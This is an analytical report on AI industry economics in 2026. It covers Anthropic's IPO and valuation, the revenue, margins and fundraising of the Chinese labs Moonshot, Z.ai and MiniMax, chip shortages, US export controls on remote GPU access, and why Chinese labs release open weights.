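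To reduce its dependence on rented capacity, Anthropic has begun to buy chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate for it. Tully notes that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so buying them directly could remove a large part of the suppliers' profit from Anthropic's costs. It also means paying for equipment in advance, and Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026. It has relied on suppliers to support some of its larger purchases. Broadcom, for example, backed a $63 billion chip deal (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

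Some of the pressure on prices could come from chip makers. Nvidia is reportedly developing open models that would compete with Anthropic's. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says Nvidia can offer these cheaply because it mainly wants to sell chips. As an American company, Nvidia could undercut the labs even if Washington banned every Chinese model.

### What investors expected

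Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so they should reflect a margin squeeze before company accounts do. Chip and AI shares fell in July after K3's launch, and Gordon asked in an article whether markets had just had a second DeepSeek shock. In the first, in January 2025, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value in one day and later more than recovered it.

The July fall is poor evidence about the labs' margins. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares yet, so investors worried about them had to sell something else. Chip makers lose sales if the labs can no longer afford so many chips, but they gain if thousands of companies start running K3 on their own hardware, which is why Semafor thought the release was good for Nvidia. Complaints about the cost of AI had been in the news since at least June, so a fall in chip shares could also reflect doubts about how long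 customers would keep increasing their spending, regardless of who made the models.

Anthropic's listing was a more direct test. On 17 November the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand was strong enough that two days later it listed at $83, offering 980 million shares for about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the shares rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion.

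Anthropic's shares then fell below $83 within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That is around $120 a share, which values Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion.

The buyers knew about K3, K3.1 Pro and the autumn price cuts, and many had read the prospectus's warning about token prices. They can't have expected Anthropic's margins to collapse soon. PitchBook had calculated that even May's $965 billion valuation required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion at gross margins of 40% to 50%, and that a margin below 35% would reduce the company's fair value by at least 70%. Anthropic's gross margin would fall from 85% to 35% only if its prices fell by 77% with no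 reduction in serving costs. PitchBook's range suggests that investors could accept a much lower gross margin if revenue grew enormously.

However, a share price that rises from below $83 to about $120 in under two weeks is not a precise forecast. Part of the rise came while newspapers were reporting OpenAI's difficulties. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic would win customers from OpenAI, which would raise Anthropic's value even if the two companies' combined profits were shrinking.

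## Whether Chinese labs can keep supplying strong models cheaply

Chinese labs can keep pressure on American labs' prices only if they can afford to train new models and have enough chips to run them. Moonshot has raised billions of dollars and probably sells K3 for more than it costs to run, but it spends far less on computing than OpenAI or Anthropic. The two Chinese rivals that publish accounts, Z.ai and MiniMax, lose more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

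### Moonshot's revenue and cash

Moonshot's annualized revenue grew about tenfold between March and August 2026. In the table, the March and June figures come from LatePost, the April figure from ChinaTechNews, and the last two from Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

| 2026 | Annualized revenue | Implied revenue for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $100 million | $8 million |
| April | $200 million | $17 million |
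| June | $300 million | $25 million |
| August | about $1 billion | $83 million |
| December (target) | $2 billion | $167 million |

These figures are much higher than the money Moonshot has received. If annualized revenue rises steadily between the dates in the table and reaches the target, Moonshot will take in about $750 million from March to December.

Companies also calculate ARR differently. LatePost explains that it can stand for annual recurring revenue, traditionally steady monthly income from subscriptions. It can also stand for annual run rate, which scales up all recent revenue to a full year, including one-off projects and tokens that customers may never buy again. Moonshot sells both subscriptions and tokens, and reports of its revenue don't show how much of each the figure includes.

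August was an unusual month to extrapolate from, because it was the first full month after K3's launch. Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, said on 18 July that annualized revenue from businesses had already multiplied and had its largest one-day rise. Some of those businesses may only have been trying K3 out. Moonshot expects to reach $2 billion through subscriptions, its own hosting and revenue-sharing with cloud companies, according to DoNews' *月之暗面Kimi K3驱动年收冲刺20亿美元* (2026; roughly "Kimi K3 drives Moonshot towards $2 billion in annual revenue").

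Moonshot has plenty of cash for a company of its size. Cheng reports that it held over $1.5 billion at the end of 2025, then raised about $3 billion from January to May and another $3.5 billion in July, for a total of about $8 billion before spending. Sacra says Moonshot reportedly closed a further round in October at a valuation of about $50 billion and plans to list in the first quarter of 2027.

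Moonshot does not appear to have disclosed a gross margin, profit or loss since the September filing, but other hosts' prices give a rough idea of its margin. The cheapest host charges 67 cents for the coding job used earlier. If Moonshot can serve K3 for that much, its gross margin on the job is at least 61% at its own price of $1.74. On K3.1 Pro, priced at $1.16 for the same job, the margin would be 42% if the two models cost the same to run.

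Moonshot's costs may be higher than the cheapest host's, though, and the estimate covers only tokens sold at list price, not subscriptions.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax earn

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong before Moonshot, and both published results for the first half of 2026 in late August. Hong Kong doesn't require an audit of half-year accounts, so these figures are less firm than annual ones. Z.ai's figures are from 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (roughly "Cloud business speeds up, Z.ai's first-half revenue up nearly 400%") and are converted at 6.75 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax's are from 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* (roughly "MiniMax's first-half revenue soars 283%").

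| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $141 million | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Cost of sales | $104 million | $96 million |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $316 million | $297 million |
| Adjusted net loss | $291 million | $293 million |

The adjusted losses leave out items such as stock-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments. MiniMax's unadjusted loss shrank by 11% to $358 million, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. TMTPost's *MiniMax 的中报魔术* (roughly "The magic trick in MiniMax's half-year report") says the company's loss narrowed while it burned cash faster.

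Both companies' prices cover their serving costs, but not by much. Z.ai's gross margin on selling model access by the token was 24.6%, up from slightly below zero a year earlier. For every dollar customers paid, Z.ai spent about 75 cents on serving them. To earn Anthropic's 85% margin at the same cost, it would have to charge five times as much.

Z.ai's current margin may be considerably higher than the reported 24.6%. The company says its average price per token roughly doubled between the start of the year and late August, while its cost of serving a token fell by about 80% in the first half. If serving cost initially equaled the price, those two changes would reduce it to about a tenth of the price, leaving a margin near 90%. The reported figure is an average over months when both changes were still under way. It could also include the cost of idle rented chips, or the 80% saving may not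 apply to every model.

A low margin at this stage doesn't show that cheap models are a bad business. Anthropic's gross margin was about 12% in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was eight times what Z.ai earned a year later. Z.ai and MiniMax both have higher gross margins than that.

Neither company's gross profit comes close to covering its research spending. Z.ai's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan from a year earlier, while its research and development spending rose by about 540 million yuan, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) (roughly "Revenue up fourfold, 2 billion in losses: Z.ai has yet to prove itself").

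Revenue has grown quickly since then. Z.ai reported annualized revenue of $1.6 billion for August, which is the month's revenue multiplied by 12. August revenue was therefore about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Six months at that rate would bring in 5.4 billion yuan. At a gross margin of 26.4%, gross profit would be about 1.4 billion yuan, or two-thirds of first-half research spending. At a 40% margin, gross profit would cover all of that spending. MiniMax's annualized revenue for August was $800 million, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) (roughly "MiniMax's first-half revenue of $117 million exceeds all of 2025, August ARR reaches $800 million").

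But research spending won't stay the same. By the end of June, Z.ai had used more than 93% of the net proceeds of its January listing, mostly on models and computing. In July it raised another $4 billion by selling new shares equal to about 4.25% of the company. That would cover nearly seven years of losses at the first-half rate, but Cheng reports that Z.ai expects to use the money before 2027. MiniMax also raised more money by selling new shares and $829 million of convertible bonds.

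Z.ai and MiniMax can therefore keep prices low as long as investors keep buying their shares. Z.ai sold shares in July at HK$1,588 each. By the end of August the price had fallen by a quarter, to HK$1,195, which was still more than ten times the listing price.

### The shortage of chips

On 19 July, within days of K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. It said requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its expectations and were nearing the limits of its computing clusters, so it was saving capacity for existing paying customers. It has since reopened subscriptions. Cheng points out that Moonshot already had more money than Z.ai did at its listing, so the problem was probably that it hadn't bought enough computing in time.

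Both Chinese and US labs can run short of chips after a launch. OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 plan in September because of demand for GPT-6 Astra, according to DoNews. Z.ai had to limit some subscribers' use after releasing GLM-5 in February. DeepSeek, whose prices set the low end of the market, charges twice as much at busy times.

US labs spend far more on computing than Chinese labs do. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing services in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to figures Cheng cites. The Information expected Anthropic to spend about $19 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's prospectus shows it spent that much in the first nine months. Z.ai's cost of sales and research spending together came to $420 million in the first half. Even if all of that went on computing, Anthropic spent 21 times as much in the same period. The $8 billion that Moonshot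 held or raised by July is less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter alone.

Moonshot and Z.ai have stayed close to the frontier partly by improving existing models instead of starting again. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with further training. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2. According to *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (吕, 2026; roughly "Z.ai's loss narrows; it stresses its changing revenue mix and answers questions on computing reserves and competition"), the company spent a month giving the model more reinforcement learning on long tasks. Z.ai says this raised the share of coding jobs the model completes by more than 50%.

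Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told investors that adding parameters brings limited benefit when computing is scarce. But labs can probably improve an old base model only so far before they need to train a new one. Training on American models' outputs can also save computing. Sacra cites a report in The Information that outputs from OpenAI's Astra helped Moonshot develop K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not publicly addressed the claim. If the report is true, better protection of those outputs would make Moonshot's next model more expensive to develop.

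### US export controls in December 2026

American rules restrict Chinese labs' access to the best chips both inside and outside China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, changed the rules several times in 2026.

In January, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made some chip sales to China easier. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. The main product affected is Nvidia's H200, an older chip than the B300. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports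 that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

BIS then made it harder for Chinese companies to get around the rules by using chips abroad. On 31 May it confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries also need licences for advanced chips, as the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Chinese labs could still rent chips in foreign data centres without importing or owning them.

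A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts such rentals. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Exporting advanced chips requires a licence if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China.
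- Computing is significant above 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. Linked data centres count as one.
- Data centres that already provided that much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now also requires a licence, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

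An H200 has about 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 chips, nearly twelve times the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for hosting K3. A Chinese lab can still rent enough foreign chips to serve a moderate number of customers, but not enough for a large training run. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train more at home and run their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

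The rule depends on who the computing is for, regardless of whose model is running, so an American host that runs K3 for American customers should be largely unaffected. Open weights make Moonshot's supply problem less important for American prices, because companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips can serve K3 even when Moonshot can't. Export controls are a bigger threat to the next Chinese model than to K3.

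Restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis data showing that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached the country, which is roughly a million chips at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. The November rule has already affected the legal market. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since then.

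Chinese chips are another way around the shortage. Z.ai told Yicai that it runs its models cheaply on about 100,000 Chinese chips. Its board secretary, Xiao Lei, said on the results call that the question had moved from whether these chips could do the work to whether they were economical. He added that the number of chips matters less than how many run reliably and produce useful tokens.

Export controls also limit what Moonshot can buy with the money from a listing. Western banks are involved in the planned share sale, Constantin notes, so Moonshot can raise foreign money more easily than it can spend it on Nvidia's best chips. If it has to pay smugglers' prices or use less efficient hardware, each dollar it raises will buy less computing than a dollar Anthropic raises.

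### Why Chinese labs publish weights

A lab short of chips can reach many more customers by letting others run its model. According to Sacra, K3 needs more memory than most open-weight models, which makes foreign hosts important to its distribution. Outside hosting also lets customers who won't send data to Beijing use K3 on American machines.

Publishing weights partly replaced advertising for Moonshot. The company spent roughly $100 million on advertising in 2024, then cut back and began distributing its models through other businesses. Its chatbot's monthly users fell 55% to about 9 million by the end of 2025, as people moved to DeepSeek. But foreign revenue overtook Chinese revenue in February 2026, and more than 70% of new users after K3's launch came from outside China. Sacra doesn't show how much of this growth came from open weights, but developers who try a downloaded model may later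 pay Moonshot to host it.

Royalties give Moonshot another reason to publish its models' weights. If large hosts sold $1 billion of K3 a year and all paid the 30% royalty Moonshot has asked for, Moonshot would receive $300 million with almost no serving cost. At an estimated gross margin of 42%, it would have to sell over $700 million of K3.1 Pro tokens itself to make the same gross profit.

Chinese government policy also favours open release. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council promised to support open-source AI communities and reward their contributors. A government that wants foreign developers to build on Chinese technology may help labs whose models earn little abroad, though that support could weaken if Beijing came to see the strongest models as a security risk.

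So far, these motives have persisted despite the move towards a listing. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights twelve days later. Its Chinese rivals' terms vary. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 have permissive licences, while Alibaba wants a revenue share from large users.

Moonshot could earn more from its models by waiting longer to publish the weights. It launched K3.1 Pro about 14 weeks after K3. If it keeps to that schedule, a twelve-day delay gives it a monopoly on each major model for about an eighth of the time until the next one. A month's delay would raise that to nearly a third. Developers would still get the weights eventually, but for much of the time other hosts could offer only Moonshot's older models.

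### What a listing would do to prices

A listing could help Moonshot keep its prices low. If it spent $1.6 billion a year on serving customers and charged them $2 billion, its gross margin would be 20%. To earn a 50% margin on the same usage, it would have to charge $3.2 billion. Listing proceeds of $3 billion would cover the $1.2 billion annual difference for two and a half years, if Moonshot had no other use for the money. A listed company can also sell more shares later, as Z.ai did six months after its listing.

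Public shareholders could instead push Moonshot to charge more. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is about 50 times its August annualized revenue, compared with about 27 times for Anthropic in early December. If investors eventually expect a dollar of annual profit for every $25 of market value, Moonshot will need to earn $2 billion a year to justify that valuation. That is equal to all the revenue it is aiming for by the end of 2026, or a fifth of its revenue if it grew to $10 billion.

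Z.ai has shown that a listed Chinese lab can raise prices. Its average price per token doubled in the months after its listing, while customers' token use grew more than fortyfold. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash at about a tenth of GLM-5.2's price. Its chairman, Liu Debing, told investors to expect prices to fall for any given level of intelligence, while labs keep some pricing power over models that can do new kinds of work. American labs have followed a similar pattern since July, cutting prices much more on their weaker models than on their best ones.

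Moonshot had already raised its prices before it filed. K3 cost over three times as much as K2.6, and its price was similar to that of Anthropic's Sonnet. The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* took this as a sign that Moonshot thought it could charge more than other Chinese labs. But seven weeks after the reported filing, Moonshot priced the stronger K3.1 Pro a third lower than K3. It is also retiring its cheapest older models.

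Competition is the most likely reason for the lower price. According to Sacra, newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had overtaken K3's July test results. Franzen reported that K3.1 Pro then passed Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's latest models on Artificial Analysis's index. The lead among Chinese labs therefore changed hands at least twice in just over three months. A lab that doubled its price in this market would soon lose customers to a similar model.

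Some of these rivals have little need to make money from models. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for them out of their other businesses and use them to sell cloud services or keep people in their apps. Alibaba also owns part of Moonshot, so it benefits if either company's models succeed. DeepSeek took in only about 475 million yuan (around $70 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to a report cited by LatePost, although its models process more tokens on OpenRouter than any other company's. It is now raising outside money too, and may go public in 2027.

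If DeepSeek's new shareholders also demand profits, the lowest prices in the market could rise. But Chinese labs could earn American margins only if nearly all of the strong ones raised prices or stopped publishing weights at about the same time. OpenAI limits how far Moonshot can raise prices, because it already sells GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot kept the weights of its next model private, hosts could still sell K3.1 Pro, which would limit prices for any work that K3.1 Pro does well enough.
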